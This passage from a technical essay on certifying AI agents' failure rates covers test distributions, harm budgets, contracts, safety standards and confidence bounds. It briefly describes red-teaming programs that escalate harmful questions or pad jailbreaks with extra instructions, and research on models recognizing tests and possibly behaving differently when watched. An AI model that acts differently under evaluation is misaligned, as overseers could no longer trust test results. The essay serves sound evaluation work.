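A company with no useful logs can write the distribution as a program. In Lumos, the programmer builds a graph whose nodes hold parts of a scenario, assigns weights to the nodes, and samples from them to form prompts. One program tests three-turn conversations by drawing a harmful question, then a question with a similar meaning, then another similar to the second. Another takes a known jailbreak and inserts extra instructions between its sentences, in random order and with a set probability.

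For the refund agent, a program could randomly choose the customer's intentions, the size of the order, whether the phone is lost and whether a "supervisor" has approved the refund. A language model would then write the messages. Anyone can rerun such a program, and it can produce situations that have never occurred, such as questions about a product that isn't on sale yet. Its users can also change the distribution by adjusting the program's probabilities, without rewriting the program.

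The programmer, however, chooses the weights. A program that makes half its customers hostile would give the example agent a failure rate of about 50 in 10,000. This is a sensible way to collect many hostile conversations, but the company must then weight each group's failure rate by that group's real share of customers. Reweighting can't correct for unrealistic conversations within a group or for tricks the programmer never thought of. A certificate from a Lumos program holds for that program's distribution, and applies to real customers only to the extent that the program's customers resemble them.

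### Artificial reference distributions

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses an unrealistic distribution of inputs that others can reproduce exactly. Its framework, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula converts them into 40 points in the token embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, and the token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. RareTrap then uses rare-event simulation to estimate how often such prompts make the tested model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself excessively.

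This procedure does nothing to make the prompts resemble what people type, and the provider's safety filter for Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73 percent of them. But it allows comparisons between models, because every model can be tested on the same distribution. Among the eight models in the main experiment, the estimated probability of an overlong reply ranged from 0.4 percent for Qwen3-14B to 100 percent for Phi-4-reasoning, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

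Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong reply was 54.5 percent with the model as its own surrogate and 0.93 percent with Qwen3-0.6B. The choice of surrogate can also change comparisons between models. With one surrogate, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar probabilities of excessive repetition, 5.7 and 5.0 percent. With another, the probabilities were 0.61 and 0.09 percent, a sevenfold difference. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of prevalence in deployment. A refund company could use such a measure to notice that a new model has become less stable, but not to predict next month's improper refunds.

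### When the distribution is uncertain

The company doesn't know what share of next month's users will be hostile. It can avoid having to guess by testing each group separately. If the upper bounds are u₁ for ordinary customers and u₂ for hostile users, then the failure rate at any hostile share h is at most

$$(1-h)\,u_1 + h\,u_2 .$$

When h changes, the company can recalculate this bound without another test. If each group's bound has 97.5 percent confidence, both hold together with at least 95 percent confidence. This method requires a large enough sample from every group and a way to tell the groups apart in the test. It also assumes that behaviour within each group stays the same. If hostile users learn a better trick, u₂ may be wrong even though their share hasn't changed.

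The company can instead ask for a guarantee that holds for every distribution in a family. Suppose the family contains every hostile share from 0 to 5 percent. The failure rate is linear in the share, so the worst case is at one end of the range, here at 5 percent. The example agent then has a worst-case rate of 5.1 in 10,000 and fails. If the family allows any share from 0 to 100 percent, the worst case is 1 in 100. A narrow family may exclude next month's actual distribution, while a very broad one may set a requirement that no useful agent can meet.

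Two simple bounds apply when the company can say roughly how far the distribution might move. Let P be the test distribution, Q the distribution in use, and p(x) the per-input failure probability, which must be the same in both settings. If no input becomes more than w times as likely, then Q(x) ≤ wP(x) for every x, and

$$p_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,p(x) \;\le\; w\sum_x P(x)\,p(x) = w\,p_P .$$

The failure rate therefore grows at most w-fold.

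The other bound uses the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. The failure rate rises most if all the probability that moves goes to inputs that always fail:

$$p_Q - p_P = \sum_x \big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)\,p(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)} \big(Q(x)-P(x)\big) = d .$$

For the example agent, suppose that the hostile share rises from 1 to 5 percent and nothing changes within the two groups. Then w is 5 and d is 0.04:

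| Quantity | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Actual rate after the shift | 5.1 in 10,000 |
| Upper bound from w = 5 | 5.5 in 10,000 |
| Upper bound from d = 0.04 | 401 in 10,000 |

The distance bound is much weaker because it allows for inputs that always fail. With d = 0.01, it permits an increase of 100 in 10,000, a hundred times the whole tolerance. If no input fails with probability above M, the increase is at most Md. With M = 1 in 100, the bound for the example is 4 in 10,000, almost exactly the true increase. But sampling can't establish M, because M must hold for every input.

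The ratio bound fails if Q includes a kind of conversation that never occurs under P, because no finite w covers it. If such conversations make up a share η of the new traffic and the rest stays within the factor w, the failure rate is at most wp_P + η. A share of only 1 in 10,000 could then use up the refund agent's whole tolerance. Before release, w, d and η are assumptions about the future. Monitoring can later check them and sometimes correct for the shift.

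### Inputs that respond to the system

A fraudster changes the distribution of inputs on purpose. He rewrites his story after a refusal, and reuses or sells any story that works. His inputs depend on the agent's replies, so they change whenever the company changes the agent, including when it fixes the fault he was exploiting. A sample collected before the fix therefore can't represent what he will do after it.

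In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to forecast failures over much larger numbers of queries. They assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. For their misuse tests, which cover only non-adaptive adversaries, a language model generated 100,000 independent queries per dangerous substance. Jones and colleagues add that data from a beta test can partly address a difference between the test and deployment distributions, but not changes over time.

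A tester can restore a fixed distribution by fixing the attacker's method. Chaudhary and colleagues do this with a program that chooses each question after reading the model's last reply. It makes the next question less similar to the harmful goal if the model refuses and more similar if it complies. The program's random choices and the model's replies together define a distribution over conversations, so an ordinary bound applies. The bound covers only this attacker and this number of turns. Another attacker may do better, and a bound for every possible attacker would amount to a per-input guarantee. In the running example, the hostile users' failure rate of 1 in 100 therefore applies only to known methods of attack.

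Ordinary customers respond to the agent as well. Bensalem and colleagues note that an agent's plans influence the world and its own later observations. Suppose the old refund agent asked for a security code at once, while the new one first asks what went wrong. Customers will then tell longer stories before the identity check, and the old logs contain few conversations of that kind. Replaying an old conversation up to some message cannot show how it would have gone with the new agent. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but these experiments concerned chat, and they warn against assuming that their results still hold after a large change in model capabilities.

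For the refund agent, it is safer to define D over the starting conditions: who the customer is, what she wants, what she knows and what state her account is in. The agent and the customer then produce the conversation together. In a test, however, someone must simulate the customer, and a simulated customer who gives up too easily makes the agent look safer than it is. The agent's behaviour also affects who contacts it. If it becomes known for paying refunds without checks, it will attract more hostile users, and its failure rate will rise even if it treats each type of user as it did before.

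### Tests that a model can recognize

A model may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell the difference by having a separate copy of the model classify complete conversations as real use or evaluations. Depending on the type of test, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of conversations from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

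The copy had been asked to look for tests. The tested model had not, and its own reasoning mentioned an evaluation much less often, in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of traditional alignment tests and 0.018 percent of real conversations. In simulated deployments, the rates on both measures and on a third were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

These figures put the total variation distance between the test distribution and real use at about 0.93 or more, because a set of conversations has probability of at least 0.989 in one and 0.054 in the other. The bound from d is therefore useless for traditional tests. Part of the distance comes from subject matter, since few customers ask exam questions. The similar rates in simulated deployments are encouraging, but they can't show that the remaining distance is below 1 in 10,000.

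Measuring recognition does not show how much it changes the failure rate. In the refund agent's tests, the signs of a test might be invented names, order numbers such as 12345 or a payment tool that always responds instantly. The company can run the same conversations with and without these signs and compare the failure rates. If failures occur in only about 1 in 10,000 runs, detecting a difference would take a very large number of runs, so the company may have to compare rates of a more common fault, such as misstating the refund policy.

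## Choosing the tolerance and the confidence level

A company can derive its tolerance from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose that a wrongful refund costs the refund company $80 on average, and that the company is willing to lose $8,000 a month in this way. With a budget H, an average cost c per bad event and N conversations a month, the tolerance is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{H}{N c} = \frac{8{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 80} = \frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

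or 100 wrongful refunds in an average month.

If conversations fail independently, an agent exactly at this tolerance exceeds 100 wrongful refunds in almost half of all months. To stay at or below 100 in 95 percent of months, it needs a failure rate of about 0.85 in 10,000. The monthly count varies more when failures share a cause, because one trick that spreads among customers can produce hundreds of refunds in a week.

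The calculation also assumes that the company bears the whole loss. If a thief collects a refund owed to another customer, that customer is harmed too, and she never agreed to the budget.

### Dividing the budget over severities and steps

If all 100 wrongful refunds came from stolen accounts and cost $1,200 each, the agent would still meet its tolerance, but the company would lose $120,000 a month. It can prevent this by setting a separate tolerance for each class of severity:

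| Class | Average loss | Tolerance | Expected cases a month | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $25 | 80 in 1,000,000 | 80 | $2,000 |
| Large refund | $200 | 18 in 1,000,000 | 18 | $3,600 |
| Stolen account | $1,200 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 | $2,400 |

The cases still add up to 100 and the losses to $8,000. But the company must now demonstrate three bounds, and the one on stolen accounts requires far more test conversations than the others.

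Long tasks need a similar division. If each of 200 steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the bad event, and the steps are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

To set a tolerance for each step, the company can divide the total tolerance by the number of steps. This is safe even if the steps are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. A total of 1 in 10,000 over 200 steps leaves 1 in 2,000,000 for each. The shares don't have to be equal. If the agent can call the refund function at only two of the 200 steps, each of those two can have 1 in 20,000, and the other steps need no share.

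### Contracts over sessions and windows

Some rules allow a brief lapse if the agent soon corrects it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, separates hard constraints, which must hold at every step, from soft ones, such as a professional tone. Let C(t) be the share of soft constraints that the agent meets at step t. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) over a session of T steps if, once the contract's preconditions hold, both of these are true:

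- With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever C(t) falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps and before the session ends.

The δ in this definition is the share of soft constraints that may fail at one time and is unrelated to the confidence level. With k = 3, an agent that becomes rude at step 10 has until step 13 to recover.

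Bhardwaj calculates how much recovery can help. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, completes 100 steps without a violation 36.6 percent of the time. If it also repairs 95 percent of its violations within the window, the probability that it leaves none unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95 percent. Recovery doesn't help with the refund rule, because violations of that rule can't be undone.

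For safety-critical uses, Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99. For the refund rule, a p of 0.99 per conversation would allow 10,000 wrongful refunds a month, a hundred times the budget.

Other papers give the three parameters different meanings. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for testing agents, interprets the contract as requiring an observed success rate above p over k consecutive observations, with a measure of behavioural drift below δ. Bensalem and colleagues describe 1 − δ as a confidence level and k as the length of a window. If p is 0.99 and k is 5, *AgentAssay*'s version requires five successes in a row, which an agent with a true success rate of only 95 percent achieves 77 percent of the time. Because the same three numbers can mean different things, a company that adopts such a contract should write out the full condition.

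### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component will do if its environment meets certain conditions. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

When the assumption fails, the contract promises nothing, so the harm budget has to cover that case as well. Let W be a refund to an impostor and A the event that the identity service gives a correct answer. Then

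$$\Pr[W] \le \Pr[W \mid A] + \Pr[\text{not } A].$$

If the agent pays an impostor in 1 of every 10,000 conversations when the service is right, and the service is wrong in 2 of every 10,000, the agent can pay impostors in up to 3 of every 10,000. The company's losses may then be three times its budget, even though the agent has met its contract.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a chain of three such contracts. In their example of a care robot, a user layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules. An operational layer checks that the surroundings lie within the certified domain, and a functional layer limits speed and force while the robot moves. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F are the events that the three layers succeed, the chain rule gives the exact probability that the whole system is safe:

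$$\Pr[\text{safe}] = \Pr[U]\,\Pr[O \mid U]\,\Pr[F \mid U, O].$$

The Fréchet–Bonferroni bound gives a minimum instead:

$$\Pr[\text{safe}] \ge \max\big(0,\ \Pr[U]+\Pr[O]+\Pr[F]-2\big).$$

The two need different information, as the paper's illustrative figures for the robot show:

| Method | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | Each layer's success rate in cases where the earlier layers succeeded (0.95, 0.94, 0.96) | 0.857 |
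| Fréchet–Bonferroni bound | Each layer's overall success rate (0.95, 0.90, 0.92) | At least 0.770 |
| Simple product | The same overall rates, and independence | 0.787 |

The chain rule gives the highest figure here because the user layer in this example is assumed to remove plans that would have caused trouble later. To find out whether a real user layer does this, the company would need test runs labelled at every layer. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that ordinary sampling theory can supply these estimates, because each step of a run depends on the steps before it. This dependence is a serious problem for estimates that count steps, but less serious if the company counts whole conversations, each started afresh and drawn independently.

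Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that starts with the Fréchet–Bonferroni figure and adds, for each pair of layers, the probability that both fail. The result is an upper bound, though they present it as a lower bound. In their example it gives 0.830, while the exact probability under the same assumptions is 0.826. A company that used it as a minimum would overstate the system's safety.

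For rare failures, the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound amounts to adding up the failure rates. If three components have failure rates of 2, 3 and 5 in 100,000, at most 1 in 10,000 conversations will have a failure. Assuming independence would lower this total by about 0.003 percent. The bound is much less useful for unreliable components. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that it falls to zero when the average success rate of m components is below 1 − 1/m, which is 75 percent for four components.

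The paper's remedy is to measure how often components succeed together and calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. On data from a four-stage system, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed minimum success rate from 25 to 41 percent. The paper warns against fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence between components instead, because if the model is wrong, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

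### When a second check adds little

The components above form a chain, in which any failure spoils the result. If their failures tend to coincide, fewer runs are affected, and a calculation that assumes independence overestimates the failure rate. With a backup, harm occurs only when both components fail, so if their failures tend to coincide, the same assumption underestimates the rate of harm.

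Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves 1 in 100 requests from hostile users, and a second model that reviews its decisions would also wrongly approve 1 in 100 of them. If their errors were independent, only 1 in 10,000 of these requests would succeed. But in 18,000 test tasks that one agent handed to another, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of the same Mistral model both failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed. With that much overlap, about 95 in 10,000 hostile requests would succeed, and the reviewer would prevent only about 5 percent of the agent's errors.

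Using a different model as the second agent significantly reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further. The refund company would have to measure the overlap on its own requests, since the figure from these tasks may not apply to them.

### When a rate is the wrong measure

Severity classes work well when the company can name the classes in advance. Otherwise it can limit some property of the whole distribution of losses. Suppose that one agent causes a loss of $10,000 in 0.1 percent of conversations and no loss in the rest, while another loses $10 in every conversation:

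| Measure | Rare large losses | Constant small losses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with a loss | 0.1% | 100% |
| Mean loss | $10 | $10 |
| 99 percent quantile | $0 | $10 |
| Mean of the worst 1 percent | $1,000 | $10 |

The mean is the same for both. The 99 percent quantile, also called the value at risk, is the smallest amount that losses stay within in at least 99 percent of conversations. It makes the first agent look harmless, because the large losses all lie beyond that point. The mean of the worst 1 percent includes them. One tenth of those conversations cost $10,000 and the others nothing, which gives $1,000. This measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If Q(u) is the loss at quantile u, then

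$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 Q(u)\,du ,$$

with β = 0.99 in the example.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses such measures to choose the standing instructions for a language model. The method runs every candidate prompt on the same validation data, scores the replies and computes an upper bound on the chosen measure for each prompt. It keeps the prompts whose bounds are below a limit α, and the company can then pick the most useful one.

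Zollo and colleagues tested 20 prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 user messages. They required a toxicity score of at most 0.05 at the 92.5 percent quantile, with 95 percent confidence. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score exceeded this limit on new data. With that prompt, the chatbot's reply at the 92.5 percent quantile suggested sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb. Among the prompts that met the requirement, the most helpful one stayed within the limit on the new data.

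A limit on a quantile is still a limit on a rate. The requirement in this experiment allows at most 7.5 percent of replies to score above 0.05, but doesn't limit how toxic those replies may be. CVaR accounts for their severity. Zollo and colleagues explain how to bound it, but in their main experiments they bound the mean, quantiles and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly losses fall on different people. Their method also requires a maximum possible loss, because otherwise the loss from a single unseen case could be any size. The refund company can set a maximum by capping refunds in software.

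### Why a stricter δ does not make the system safer

Changing δ changes only the test. Suppose the agent fails in 4 of 100,000 independent test conversations. The exact upper bound on its failure rate is 0.92 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, 1.16 at 99 percent and 1.48 at 99.9 percent. The agent passes at 95 percent and fails at the two higher levels, but it would make the same number of wrongful refunds in each case.

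With a smaller δ, fewer bad agents pass, but more good ones fail unless the company collects more data. The right value therefore depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the company can withdraw a bad agent within a day, 95 percent confidence may be enough, but it needs more if the approval is hard to reverse.

The confidence level should also account for the number of attempts. If the company tests 20 unacceptable versions of the agent separately at 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64 percent, even with independent test data. Zollo and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that, with probability 1 − δ, all the prompts they keep meet the limit. A simple way to get the same guarantee is to divide δ by the number of versions, which means testing each of the 20 at 99.75 percent confidence. The company can divide δ among the three severity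 classes in the same way.

### How established industries set their numbers

Aviation derives its best-known target from a harm budget. Under AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on certification rule 25.1309 for large aeroplanes, each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. According to the guidance, regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, which left a budget of one in 10 million per flight hour for all such failures together. The regulators then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided by 100. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. The rules address software errors through a more rigorous development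 process instead of a failure probability.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a protective function needed at most once a year, level 1 allows failure in 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 of the cases where it is needed, and level 4 in 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the limits are per hour, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures at level 1 down to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at level 4. The refund agent is in constant use, so the hourly limits are the relevant comparison, even though its tolerance might look close to level 4 on the scale for rarely needed functions. Its 100 wrongful refunds a month are about 0.14 an hour, roughly 14,000 times the weakest limit at level 1. A wrongful refund rarely injures anyone, so the company doesn't need to meet these limits, but it shouldn't use the standard's labels.

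British safety law adds a duty to keep reducing risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests that an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. It treats a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an employer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By the same reasoning, a refund company that meets its tolerance should still add a $200-a-month check that prevents half of its $8,000 in losses.

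### What AI law and company frameworks say

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to choose thresholds before testing, but it doesn't specify what those thresholds should be. Under Article 9, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, takes a similar approach to the most serious risks. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. They may express their estimates in numbers or in words. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote a template based mainly on the code. The template includes a step for this decision, called "risk acceptance determination".

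METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks for severe risks. The versions it lists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly tie safeguards to capabilities described in words, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. These thresholds don't limit how often a model may misbehave.

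At least one company, xAI, did publish such a limit. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, and an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries. Neither number appears in the discussion of acceptable risk in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June 2026. xAI now says it reviews risk tiers, applies safety margins and makes an overall judgement based on all the evidence.

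### The dispute over numerical thresholds

The main argument for a number is that others can check it. A company that promises "acceptable" risk can decide what the word means after seeing the results. A numerical limit can also be divided among components and compared with an upper bound. Publishing the number lets outsiders dispute the level of risk itself, which matters when the people at risk had no part in setting it.

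Critics reply that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. The objection is strong for catastrophic risks. xAI itself writes that the likelihood of particular loss-of-control scenarios is difficult to predict. Even in aviation, which has long accident records, engineers do not assign a failure probability to software errors.

Supporters can answthat a company chooses its tolerance and measures only the failure rate. The refund company can choose 1 in 10,000 without knowing its agent's failure rate, and if the evidence is too weak to show that the agent meets this tolerance, the company can say so. This answer is convincing for refunds, which the company can count, but much less so for events that nobody has observed, where any comparison with the threshold would depend on a series of disputed assumptions. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that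 companies use numerical risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This compromise seems right for catastrophic risks, as long as the company publishes the reasoning that connects the two.

A specification can also set a precise limit on the wrong event, or one that is far too lenient. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and calls xAI's thresholds nearly meaningless. The limit of 1 answer per 20 restricted queries is also weak against a persistent user. At that rate, a user who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

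The same post shows why a poor threshold can still be useful. xAI wrote that Grok Code Fast 1's MASK results raised no serious concerns because the model was meant for coding. The post objects that xAI's stated criterion made no exception for intended use. Outsiders could point out this inconsistency because xAI had published a definite limit.

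## Testing whether the failure rate is within tolerance

Once the refund company has chosen a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and a confidence level of 95 percent, it can calculate how many conversations to test. The calculation assumes that the agent doesn't change during the test, that the conversations are independent draws from the chosen distribution, and that the log correctly shows every improper refund.

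### Passing with no failures

An agent with failure rate p completes n independent conversations without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For an unacceptable agent, p is above ε, so this probability is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. A tester who passes only agents with no failures at all therefore needs

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

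At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the test takes about 3/ε conversations:

| Tolerance | Conversations at 95 percent confidence | Conversations at 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

This test also rejects many good agents. An agent with half the permitted failure rate, 0.5 in 10,000, gets through 29,956 conversations without a failure only 22 percent of the time. Even an agent with a tenth of the permitted rate passes only 74 percent of the time. The company can improve these odds with a longer test that allows some failures.

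### Allowing for failures

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would have probability δ. For x failures in n conversations, it is the value p̄ that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\,\bar p^{\,k}(1-\bar p)^{n-k} = \delta .$$

With x = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − p̄)ⁿ, which gives the zero-failure bound again.

Suppose that the agent makes 3 improper refunds in 30,000 test conversations. The observed rate equals the tolerance of 1 in 10,000, but the upper bound is 2.6 in 10,000, so the agent doesn't pass. The corresponding lower bound is 0.27 in 10,000, so the result doesn't show that the agent violates the specification either. In a test of this size, zero failures show that the agent meets the tolerance, seven or more show that it doesn't, and one to six are inconclusive.

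A larger test makes it easier for a good agent to pass:

| Failures allowed | Test conversations needed | Chance that an agent with a rate of 0.5 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% |
| 5 | about 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | about 170,000 | 77% |

A tolerance limits the failure rate only from above, so the one-sided bound is enough. Many published intervals, including the one Nazeri and colleagues use, are two-sided and put half of δ at each end. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval drops below 1 in 10,000 only after 36,887 conversations without a failure.

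Small samples limit what this method can certify. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven open models to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. A model answered on its own if its confidence reached a threshold, and otherwise passed the question to a person. Shen used 200 questions for each of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, and in only three found a threshold at which the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate was at most 20 percent.

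With a limit of 10 percent, none did. Yet Qwen2.5-14B, which answered almost every question in a separate test on school science, got only 8.1 percent of them wrong. Even if the threshold is fixed beforehand, 200 answers can show an error rate below 10 percent only if at most 12 are wrong. Shen used the same questions to choose the threshold and to certify it, and therefore also divided δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates, at most 8 of the 200 answers could be wrong.

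### The normal approximation and Hoeffding's bound

Many evaluations use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where p̂ is the observed rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends intervals of this type for tests with many questions. But if there are no failures, p̂ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, whether the tester ran 20 conversations or 20,000. The exact upper bound after 20 conversations without a failure is 14 percent.

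Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, used simulated tests to measure how often CLT-based 95 percent intervals contain a model's true accuracy. They drew each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the intervals contained it 92.5 percent of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples. For rare failures, however, its accuracy depends on the expected number of failures, which can be small even in a large test. For example, if an agent's failure rate is just above a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and the tester applies a one-sided normal bound to 30,000 conversations, the agent passes if it fails at most once. This happens about 20 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

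Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's approximate interval or a Bayesian interval, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. This is good advice for reporting a benchmark score, but the extra width is worth having for a certificate, because Clopper–Pearson bounds hold with at least the stated confidence at every failure rate. With no failures, the one-sided 95 percent Wilson bound falls below 1 in 10,000 after 27,053 conversations. An agent that fails at exactly that rate has a 6.7 percent chance of getting that far without a failure, which exceeds the 5 percent allowed.

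Hoeffding's bound, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, is always valid but often very loose. For n independent results between 0 and 1, with true average p,

$$\Pr[\,p - \hat p \ge t\,] \le e^{-2nt^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

is enough for a margin of t. A margin of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence takes 14,979 conversations, about 50 times the 299 that can show a rate below 1 in 100. A margin of 1 in 10,000 takes about 150 million. The bound is loose for rare failures because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a failure rate of one half.

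For a yes-or-no event, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is always at least as tight as Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's bound is useful when the results are not yes or no, because the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to them. For example, the company could score each conversation by the money it lost, as a share of a $500 cap on refunds. Hoeffding's bound can also help in planning, because its margin doesn't depend on the failure rate and so is known before the test starts.

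### Stopping when the result looks good

All of these bounds assume that the tester chose n in advance. Suppose the tester runs 29,956 conversations, sees one failure, and continues to about 47,400, where one failure would be acceptable. An agent whose failure rate is just above the tolerance passes at the first stop 5 percent of the time and at the second stop another 2.6 percent of the time. If the tester keeps extending the test until five failures would be acceptable, the agent's total chance of passing rises to about 13 percent. If testing continues indefinitely, the ordinary upper bound is certain to fall below the true failure rate at some point.

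Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a decision after every observation. The tester names a good failure rate p₀ and a bad one p₁, and keeps track of how much better the good rate explains the results:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_0}{p_1}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}\right)^{n-x}.$$

Let p₀ be 0.2 in 10,000 and p₁ be 1 in 10,000. Each conversation without a failure then raises Λ by 0.008 percent, and each failure divides it by five. The tester passes the agent when Λ reaches 20, rejects it when Λ falls to 1/20, and otherwise continues. (Wald's own approximate limits for 5 percent error rates are 19 and 1/19.)

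An agent with no failures passes after about 37,400 conversations, and each failure adds about 20,100 to the number required. Two failures in the first 2,700 conversations lead to rejection. On average, the test takes roughly 60,000 conversations for an agent at the good rate and 40,000 for one at the bad rate. A fixed-size test with the same limits on both kinds of error takes about 91,500.

The tester can check Λ as often as she likes because, for an agent with failure rate p₁, Λ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Its expected value after the next conversation equals its current value. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching $20. For an agent with a failure rate above p₁, the game is unfavourable and the chance is even lower. The zero-failure test is the special case p₀ = 0, in which Λ reaches 20 after 29,956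 conversations without a failure, but a single failure permanently reduces it to zero.

An anytime-valid bound applies the same idea to every possible failure rate. The tester keeps a separate Λ for each candidate rate and rules out those whose Λ has reached 1/δ. The upper bound is the highest rate not ruled out. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below the true failure rate during the test. The company can therefore stop when its money runs out or the result looks good, and it can extend an inconclusive test. The bound is somewhat wider, so in this example the company needs 37,400 conversations without a failure instead of 29,956. The bound applies to one fixed agent, so if the company repairs a fault during the test, it has to start counting again.

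### Counting repeated replies as independent

Suppose that a tester sends a model 1,000 prompts and collects 10 replies to each. The 10,000 replies are not independent draws, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between two replies to one prompt, and there are m replies per prompt, the variance of the observed rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent replies. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With ρ = 0.5, the replies carry as much information as

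$$\frac{10{,}000}{1+9\times 0.5} \approx 1{,}818$$

independent cases. For a yes-or-no event, ρ is the share of the total variance p(1 − p) that comes from differences between inputs.

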